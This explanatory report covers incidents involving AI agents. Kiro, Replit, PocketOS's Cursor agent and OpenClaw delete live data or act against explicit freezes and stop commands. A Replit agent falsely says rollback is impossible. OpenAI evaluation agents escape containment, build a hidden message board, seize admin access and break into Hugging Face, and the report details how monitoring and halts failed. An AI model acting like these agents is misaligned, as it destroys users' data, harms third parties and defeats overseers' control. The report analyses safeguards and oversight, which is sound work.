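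Amazon employees also built a leaderboard, Kirorank, that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon said that token counts would not affect performance evaluations, but one employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it" (quoted by HRD). Another admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee used AI too little, 404 Media reported. Amazon eventually closed the leaderboard, saying it had served its purpose, but several employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

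Amazon's assurance about evaluations may have been literally true. A manager can ignore the token count and still ask in a review what the employee has done with AI. But employees who know their manager can see the count have little reason to assume it won't affect their review.

At Meta, too, an employee built the best-known ranking, "Claudeonomics". It covered roughly 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. It came down after The Information wrote about it. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, nevertheless endorsed heavy spending on AI. Roytburg reported that he said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, and that he advised, "Keep doing it. No limit." Meta and Microsoft also use AI-related metrics, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How Much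 Are You Using Our AI?*.

### The Kiro disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, let Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to a service for 13 hours. The Financial Times published this account in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and includes AWS's full statement.

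The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Tech Brew (2026) greatly overstated it by writing that "Kiro took down AWS for 13 hours". Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its own figure for how long it lasted, and said that no customer had contacted it about the problem. A far more disruptive 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 affected Snapchat, Venmo and other services. The company blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

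Two safeguards could have prevented the deletion in December. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, although users can configure which actions it may take. AWS also normally required a second person to approve such a change. But it gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and this engineer could make changes without a second approval. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It is unclear whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment, or whether the engineer had already allowed it to act without asking.

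Both safeguards work before the agent acts, which matters because a deletion can finish in minutes while rebuilding takes hours. Even someone with full authority to halt Kiro would have achieved little after the environment was gone. Some small firms that lost databases to agents had the same problem. An organisation therefore has to require somebody's approval before an agent takes an action that is hard to undo.

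After the incident, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It also wrote an internal postmortem, but the public knows about the incident mainly from leaks and Amazon's replies to them.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that it affected AWS.

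### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026. During the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) describes the company's response in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a regular weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. Attendance was normally optional, but he asked staff to come, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference beforehand. The Financial Times saw both versions and CNBC saw the original wording, Fortune (2026) reported.

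The deletion may have simply removed a mistaken claim, but it could also have protected a tool that senior managers were promoting. Either way, the people at the meeting would have learned more from an explicit correction, such as a line saying that someone had suspected AI-assisted changes but the evidence did not support this. Removing the reference gave them less reason to examine whether the suspicion was right.

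Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI, and that it would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. News organisations reported two new rules:

- Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes this from the Financial Times.
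- For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would have to document their changes and get two people to review them before release. NDTV attributes this "code safety reset" to internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

Amazon disputed much of this. It said that the incidents were unrelated to each other, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI and said its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have had. It also denied reports that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements.

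Amazon's denial contradicts the reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes. It does not necessarily contradict the 90-day reset, because a rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviewers applies whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore have made it harder to release code even if everything in the denial is true.

### Agent failure or access failure

Amazon explained both cases in much the same way, saying that a person had made a mistake and the company's controls had let it spread. It called the December case "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". One can test this claim by imagining one factor changed at a time and asking whether the outage would still have happened.

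If Kiro had held only ordinary permissions, a second person would have had to approve the change and might well have stopped it. Its broad access was therefore a cause, as Amazon says. The agent's choice was also a cause if a competent engineer, working by hand with the same permissions, would have chosen a safer repair. "User error, not AI" is a poor way to frame the question because both can be causes.

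It is hard to judge whether the engineer would have chosen differently. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal repair in cloud computing if the environment is a test copy or another copy is serving customers. To assess Kiro's choice, one would need to know what the engineer asked for, whether the agent could detect that customers depended on the system, and what it showed the engineer before it acted.

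A single outage also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people. To find out, Amazon would have to compare the rate of harmful changes with and without agents, adjusting for the difficulty of the work. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish such a comparison. The original wording of Treadwell's document suggests that at least one person in his part of the company suspected a pattern.

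Critics of Amazon's reply have also overreached. A company should add mandatory peer review after discovering that one person could change a live system alone, so the new safeguards are consistent with Amazon's claim of user error, although The Decoder thought they fit poorly with it. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that in this case an agent made it. That is a reason to include the agent in the explanation, but it does not show that a person would have been safer.

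Much of what the organisation needs to fix is the same under either explanation. Somebody gave the engineer those permissions, somebody decided that the agent should inherit them, and nobody required a second approval. A postmortem that stops at "user error" doesn't examine those decisions. Amazon's account of the March incident is better in this respect, because it said the company's own systems had let an error spread, and the company can fix those systems.

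If the problem is only access, Amazon can tighten permissions for everyone and treat Kiro like any other tool, but if agents choose destructive repairs more readily than engineers do, they also need their own limits, such as an account that cannot delete live systems. Agents may need those limits even if they are no more careless than people, because they can make many more changes. In a hypothetical case where one change in 10,000 causes an outage, a team that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 should expect an outage about every three months instead of every ten, even though each change is no riskier than before.

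Some Amazon employees also believe that quality has declined. A software engineer in the retail division told the Guardian that pressure to use AI had "resulted in worse quality code" (quoted by People Matters). The newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen current and former employees, out of a corporate workforce in the hundreds of thousands. Their accounts show that some staff felt pressured to use tools they did not trust, but not how often this led to faulty code.

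### Meta's data exposure in March 2026

Something similar happened at Meta in the same month that the Amazon engineer followed an agent's bad advice. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The Information first reported the incident, citing internal messages and an incident report.

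The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, and the resulting chain of events exposed sensitive company and user data to Meta engineers without permission to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, and Meta rated it at the second-highest level of severity, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled" and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* noted that the internal report mentioned other contributing problems, but the coverage does not specify them. It is also unclear who noticed the exposure and who closed it. The exposure may therefore have lasted two hours because of slow detection, a slow decision or a difficult repair, each of which would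 need a different remedy.

The agent only posted advice, and the second employee acted on it and changed the permissions. The exposure could have been prevented if the agent had waited for approval before posting, if the second employee had checked the advice with a specialist, or if Meta's systems had blocked a change that opened sensitive data so widely. Because the agent did not wait, the engineer who had started it had no chance to read the answer and reject it.

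Having a person carry out an agent's suggestion is a weak safeguard if that person lacks the knowledge to judge it. People who ask technical questions on a forum usually do not know the answer, and they tend to assume that whoever replies has some grounds for the reply. At Meta, the engineer best placed to supply those grounds had not approved the post.

### A firm that ordered its engineers to double their output

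A handful of outages and one data exposure are weak evidence about the usual effect of pushing staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better data, from an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before it joins the main version.

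The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month:

| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
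| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so its cause is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adopting AI of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

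The developers do not seem to have gamed the target as Amazon's staff gamed their leaderboard. The typical pull request grew, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made it smaller. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The developers may have avoided gaming the target partly because the company counted merged changes. These are harder to fake than token use because they have to pass review, while an agent can use up tokens on a pointless task. Larger changes are not always more useful, though, and the researchers could not measure the value of the added code.

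Code quality did not visibly collapse either. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within one or two weeks. These findings are evidence that a demand for more output need not quickly fill a company's software with faulty code.

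Reverts count only the failures that someone notices, traces to a change and fixes by undoing that change. They miss faults that nobody has found and faults that engineers repair with new code. Each revert also counts once, whether the mistake misplaced a button or stopped customers from paying for six hours. The share of pull requests reverted can stay flat while the number of reverts rises. At this company, reverts per developer grew about 1.4-fold as pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

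The measure would also miss much of what went wrong at Amazon and Meta. Meta's agent posted on a forum, which involves no pull request, and an agent that deletes a live environment directly may not create one either. The study by He and colleagues had no data on outages, so a company could match its results exactly and still have more incidents.

The findings on review are more relevant to whether someone can stop a bad change. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by shifting review to software. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were 310 in a period of the same length afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

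Human reviewers still wrote comments on more pull requests in total than before, and automated reviewers may catch faults that tired people miss. But pull requests with written comments took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes without waiting for a person.

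He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Amazon's reported two-reviewer rule would protect its critical systems in this way, but would take up considerable engineering time. The company had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October 2025, and it is unclear how many of those who left could have done the reviews.

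## Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw: users without a working stop

Amazon could respond to its outages by requiring more engineers to review each change, but a founder building an app alone has no second reviewer, safety team or on-call responder. If an agent starts doing damage, such users depend on whatever limits the vendor built into the product. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, the vendors added important limits only after a customer complained in public.

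### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service in which customers describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs it, a practice known as vibe coding. The company's website called it "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with the agent and posted about his progress.

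After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data. According to SaaStr's account, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. It still ran the destructive commands after some database queries returned no results.

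The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not help, because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduced. Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, according to The Stack, but SaaStr found that the agent had no access to that documentation. A company with an on-call responder could have asked that person about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

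Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Until then, Replit's apps had used a single database for both testing and live customers, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit began giving each app separate test and live databases and, by default, let the agent work only on the test one. It also announced a simpler way to restore earlier versions, agent access to the documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

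SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that users could enforce a freeze even with the planning mode. The separate database matters more, since it would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent made changes during the freeze. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and users restore production data through a separate procedure. Someone in Lemkin's position would benefit from learning this procedure before an emergency.

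### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mostly car hire firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

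To do so, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, which was gone in nine seconds. Crane was watching the agent and could do nothing, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article by the British accountancy body ICAEW.

Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

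Railway restored all of the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for the company. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that connects agents to live systems "faster than it's building the safety architecture". He accepted little blame himself. He came closest when he wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

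Much of the press coverage centred on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. One was a ban on destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Such statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because the model composes them afterwards, when asked. But if this one was accurate, a rule against destroying important data would not have helped much, because the agent did not recognise that the data was important.

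### A warning at Railway eleven days earlier

Railway already had the safeguard that PocketOS needed. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, took effect at once.

On 13 April a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the company's API and lost a production database. The customer asked on its support forum whether Railway could recover the data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent. The thread later closed automatically, and nobody had reported in it that the data was recovered.

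The employee could explain the gap, but seems to have treated it as documented behaviour rather than a danger to report. If Railway's disaster backups could restore PocketOS's database, they might also have restored this customer's. Crane had a better chance of being heard, because he contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes and his post spread widely. Within about a week, Railway had made API deletions wait 48 hours too, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data with one request (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

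### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had let it manage a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting and archiving without asking.

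Yue blamed the size of the real inbox, in posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That fits poorly with her explanation and is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of itself.

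At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. In the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to clear old e-mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended all the processes there. By then it had binned or archived hundreds of messages, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that her success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

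OpenClaw had a stop command, but Yue had not found it. Readers told her afterwards that a plain "stop" would have worked, Tom's Hardware reported. The code confirms this. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that OpenClaw used to end a run only when the whole message was "/stop" or one of six single words, such as "stop" or "abort". OpenClaw treats other messages as ordinary conversation. Depending on the settings, it passes them to the agent as guidance during the run or holds them until the run has finished, according to its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

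Yue's three commands all contained extra words. Adding "OpenClaw" to "stop" probably turned a command that the software would have carried out into a message that the model could ignore. The developers quickly expanded the list of stop phrases. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, recognised all three of Yue's phrases (OpenClaw, 2026).

Yue decided to stop the agent about a minute after noticing a problem. She then failed at the fifth step, carrying out the halt, because she had never needed the procedure before and had no colleague who knew it.

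### Instructions and enforced limits

In each case someone had given the agent a suitable rule, or something close to one, as text. A model usually follows such text, but it may misjudge whether a rule applies, give it less weight than the task, or lose it altogether. Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing," referring to the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. An enforced limit uses ordinary software to refuse or delay an action, whatever the agent decides.

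| Case | Written instruction | Enforced limit that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | A production database the agent cannot reach |
| PocketOS | Run no destructive commands unless asked | A token that can only manage domains; a delay before deletion |
| OpenClaw | Suggest deletions, then wait for approval | Permission to read e-mail but not delete it |

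Withholding a permission limits an agent even when nobody is watching, if the agent cannot get that permission elsewhere. PocketOS's agent was working on a test copy but found a token that gave it access to the live system. Crane complained that every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that this was not obvious when creating one. Most of Railway's options restricted where a token worked, such as in one project, rather than what it could do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

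A delay before deletion can work even if nobody foresaw how the agent would go wrong, but someone has to notice the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The delay would not help if an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened for a month. It also does not protect against other harmful actions, such as sending a confidential e-mail.

Requiring a person's approval also works, as long as the agent cannot give that approval itself. Crane proposed confirmation by text message or e-mail. Railway's built-in agent must show the user destructive changes for review before they take effect. In May 2026 a customer feared that this agent had erased a database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). An automated reply pointed out that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so Railway had never applied them.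 Another customer reported that the same agent had deleted a disk of data (johanstivenrengifo, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). Nobody replied in that thread, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguard failed.

### Who should build the limits

Vendors have weak incentives to slow their products down. OpenClaw's website advertised that it "Clears your inbox", and Railway promoted a new way to connect agents to its service the day before PocketOS lost its data. Confirmation requests irritate customers every time they appear, while a lost database harms only a few customers, who bear most of the loss themselves. Customers also can't easily tell which service is safer until something goes wrong, so a vendor can advertise safety without building much of it.

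Railway had a respectable reason for instant deletion. Abdelwahab explained that customers' automated scripts relied on the API carrying out requests immediately. But the company already offered a delay on its website and added one to the API within days of Crane's complaint, so the main obstacle was probably the lack of a strong enough reason to prioritise the work, rather than the engineering.

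Others put more of the responsibility on users, who chose what their agents could reach. Writing for the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, Jason Priebe (2026) argued in *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* that PocketOS suffered a failure of permissions and governance that could equally have involved a careless contractor. In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, a developer named Arthur said that the Replit agent had write access to production and wrote, "That is the entire incident." On this view, customers should treat an agent like any untested program and give it as little access as possible.

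Some evidence suggests that many firms are less careful. ICAEW cited a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, in which 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents "before feeling fully prepared". It also cited the consultancy Deloitte's finding that 85% of companies intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them. These figures may overstate the problem, because Monte Carlo and Deloitte both profit when companies worry about being unprepared, and few people feel fully prepared for any new technology.

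The argument about permissions offers the right remedy but is less convincing about who is to blame. Of the four failures Priebe listed at PocketOS, three were in Railway's design: tokens with too much power, deletion without confirmation, and backups stored with the data. Only the fourth, the lack of an approval step in Cursor, was plausibly the customer's choice. Users cannot meaningfully choose a permission they do not know they are granting. Less than two weeks before Yue's posts, Fortune (2026) had warned that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realised.

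Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, used the phrase "accountability laundering" to describe companies escaping blame by saying the algorithm did it. Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that she wanted an audit of the whole chain of events to establish who was responsible. Such an audit would be easier at Replit, which supplied both the agent and the database, than at PocketOS, which used a model from Anthropic, a tool from Cursor and storage from Railway.

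A sensible division of responsibility would give each safeguard to whoever can provide it most easily. PocketOS could have kept an independent backup, especially as Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted the volume's backups. Only Railway could add a delay to its own API. The car hire firms, which had customers at the counter on Saturday morning, could do neither.

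## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: the alerts and the decisions not to stop

OpenAI had most of what the customers of Replit and Railway lacked: monitoring tools, on-call responders, a security team and control over the systems its agents used. Yet in July 2026 its agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in. They let the agents continue the first two times, and the third time they restarted the evaluations about two days later.

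The fullest account of these decisions is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. It covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI is therefore almost the only source on what its staff knew and decided.

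The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

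| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service fails, and responders find that agents have taken it over | Takes the service offline, repairs and rebuilds it |
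| 7 July | The rebuilt service is running | Resumes the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | No stop on record |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC | Begins stopping runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20–25 July | Responders connect the agents to the break-in | Blocks the evaluation, shuts down the models and stops training the main one |

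### May and June: two sightings and no stop

The message board began during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did, including any rule-breaking that helped it succeed. Late May was a good time to intervene because the models were still learning.

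An internal team saw an agent using the message board around then, and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts names the team or establishes whom, if anyone, it told. The team may have reported the problem to someone who did nothing, or may have thought it was only a curiosity. In either case, the team noticed the problem, but a later step needed to stop the system failed.

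On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

The responders found the source of the alert and described the agents' behaviour correctly, but they failed to recognise what it meant. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by any employee. Allspaw made a similar complaint about the SEC's order on Knight Capital.

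One can guess at some of the reasons. In ordinary security work, responders can close a case when the alarm turns out to come from the company's own authorised test. ExploitGym also asks agents to attack software, so an attack by an agent may look like part of its job. But these agents were attacking the environment meant to contain them rather than the targets they had been given. OpenAI observed that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

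The word "advised" suggests that the on-call staff may not have had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has not said who received this advice or whether that person considered it. It later promised to clarify who may stop a run, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

The agents had gained administrator control of the package service the evening before the alert. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, so the agents kept that control for about nine days. Pausing the run for a day to inspect the service would probably have exposed the problem much sooner.

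### The restart of 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken it over. The responders shut the service down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was OpenAI's first recorded stop.

OpenAI had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. The company blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, removed a password they had shared and told the software's developer about the flaw. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

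This was a quick and competent repair of a faulty server, but it dealt only with how the agents had taken control. It did not address why agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated to do so, or whether they would try again. Knight Capital's narrow repair after its 2011 pricing error had the same weakness.

OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' exchanges were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders may have been unaware of it, because the third step, reporting, had failed at least once and perhaps twice.

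The leaders' ignorance of the messages then undermined the sixth step, the decision to restart. They could reasonably think that a software flaw had caused the problem and that they had fixed it. Someone who knew about the messages would have wanted to know how the agents would behave on the rebuilt service before letting thousands of them use it. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, what evidence that person required, or whether a deadline played any part.

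The repair held for about a day. Agents regained internet access shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July by exploiting a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in new experiments, including further batches on 10 and 11 July, as the break-in was beginning. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

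### From the break-in to the first stops

OpenAI's alarms brought responders to the right place before and after the break-in, but no alarm led to a response during it. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works and look for signs of misconduct. It used this monitoring on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these evaluations.

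According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' detection of this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing them on the same incident overstates how well they work. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on 27 June.

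When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it said that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it on Hugging Face's own systems. Many of the agents had also stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI ended the break-in on purpose. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer that might have lost data.

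OpenAI's own systems remained exposed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. OpenAI's report says they did so "shortly after" investigating the alert, but this was five hours and 34 minutes after the alert was raised. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems.

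The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at weekends, the second on Independence Day weekend. Three dates are weak evidence that staffing was a factor, and OpenAI has not blamed it. But agents run at weekends, so a company that relies on people to stop them needs enough people on duty then who are able and willing to do it.

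OpenAI responded better on 19 July than on 27 June. Staff again traced an alert to ExploitGym, and this time they stopped it, before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face. They discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Completing the halt took much longer than starting it. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation altogether, disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The fifth step, carrying out the halt, therefore required searching for everything that was still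 running. OpenAI has since begun building tools to find and stop evaluations across the whole company.

### Would a halt on 27 June have prevented the break-in?

A halt on 27 June would have ended that evaluation run, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started at least ten days later. The halt could have prevented the break-in only by changing something about those later runs.

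The early July shutdown is a fairly good test of what a halt alone would have achieved. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and wiped the message board. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart and reached Hugging Face's internal data within four days. If OpenAI had made the same repair on 27 June and restarted two days later, agents moving at the same pace would have broken in around 3 July, more than a week earlier than they did.

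Part of the explanation is that the main model had been trained during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. Wiping the board deleted the messages, but the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had become much more common as the run went on. Halting an evaluation does not change the model, so the next evaluation starts with the same learned behaviour.

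For that reason, a stop in late May might have achieved more than one in late June, by shortening the period in which the model was rewarded for using these channels. The tendency to use them might still have survived, since OpenAI believes it grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together using an approved tool.

A halt on 27 June would have given people time and a reason to investigate. They might well have discovered the agents' administrator control and told the leaders about the message board. They might also have noticed which tasks were causing trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some of these were probably impossible, which would have given agents more reason to look for an illegitimate way to succeed. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

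OpenAI could then have removed those tasks before restarting, or extended the monitoring it already used elsewhere to the evaluation. Either change would have made the break-in less likely, and both together might have prevented it. A halt followed by a quick repair would probably have failed, as it did in July. The restart of 7 July was a worse mistake than the advice of 27 June, because by then responders had proof that agents had taken over a server.

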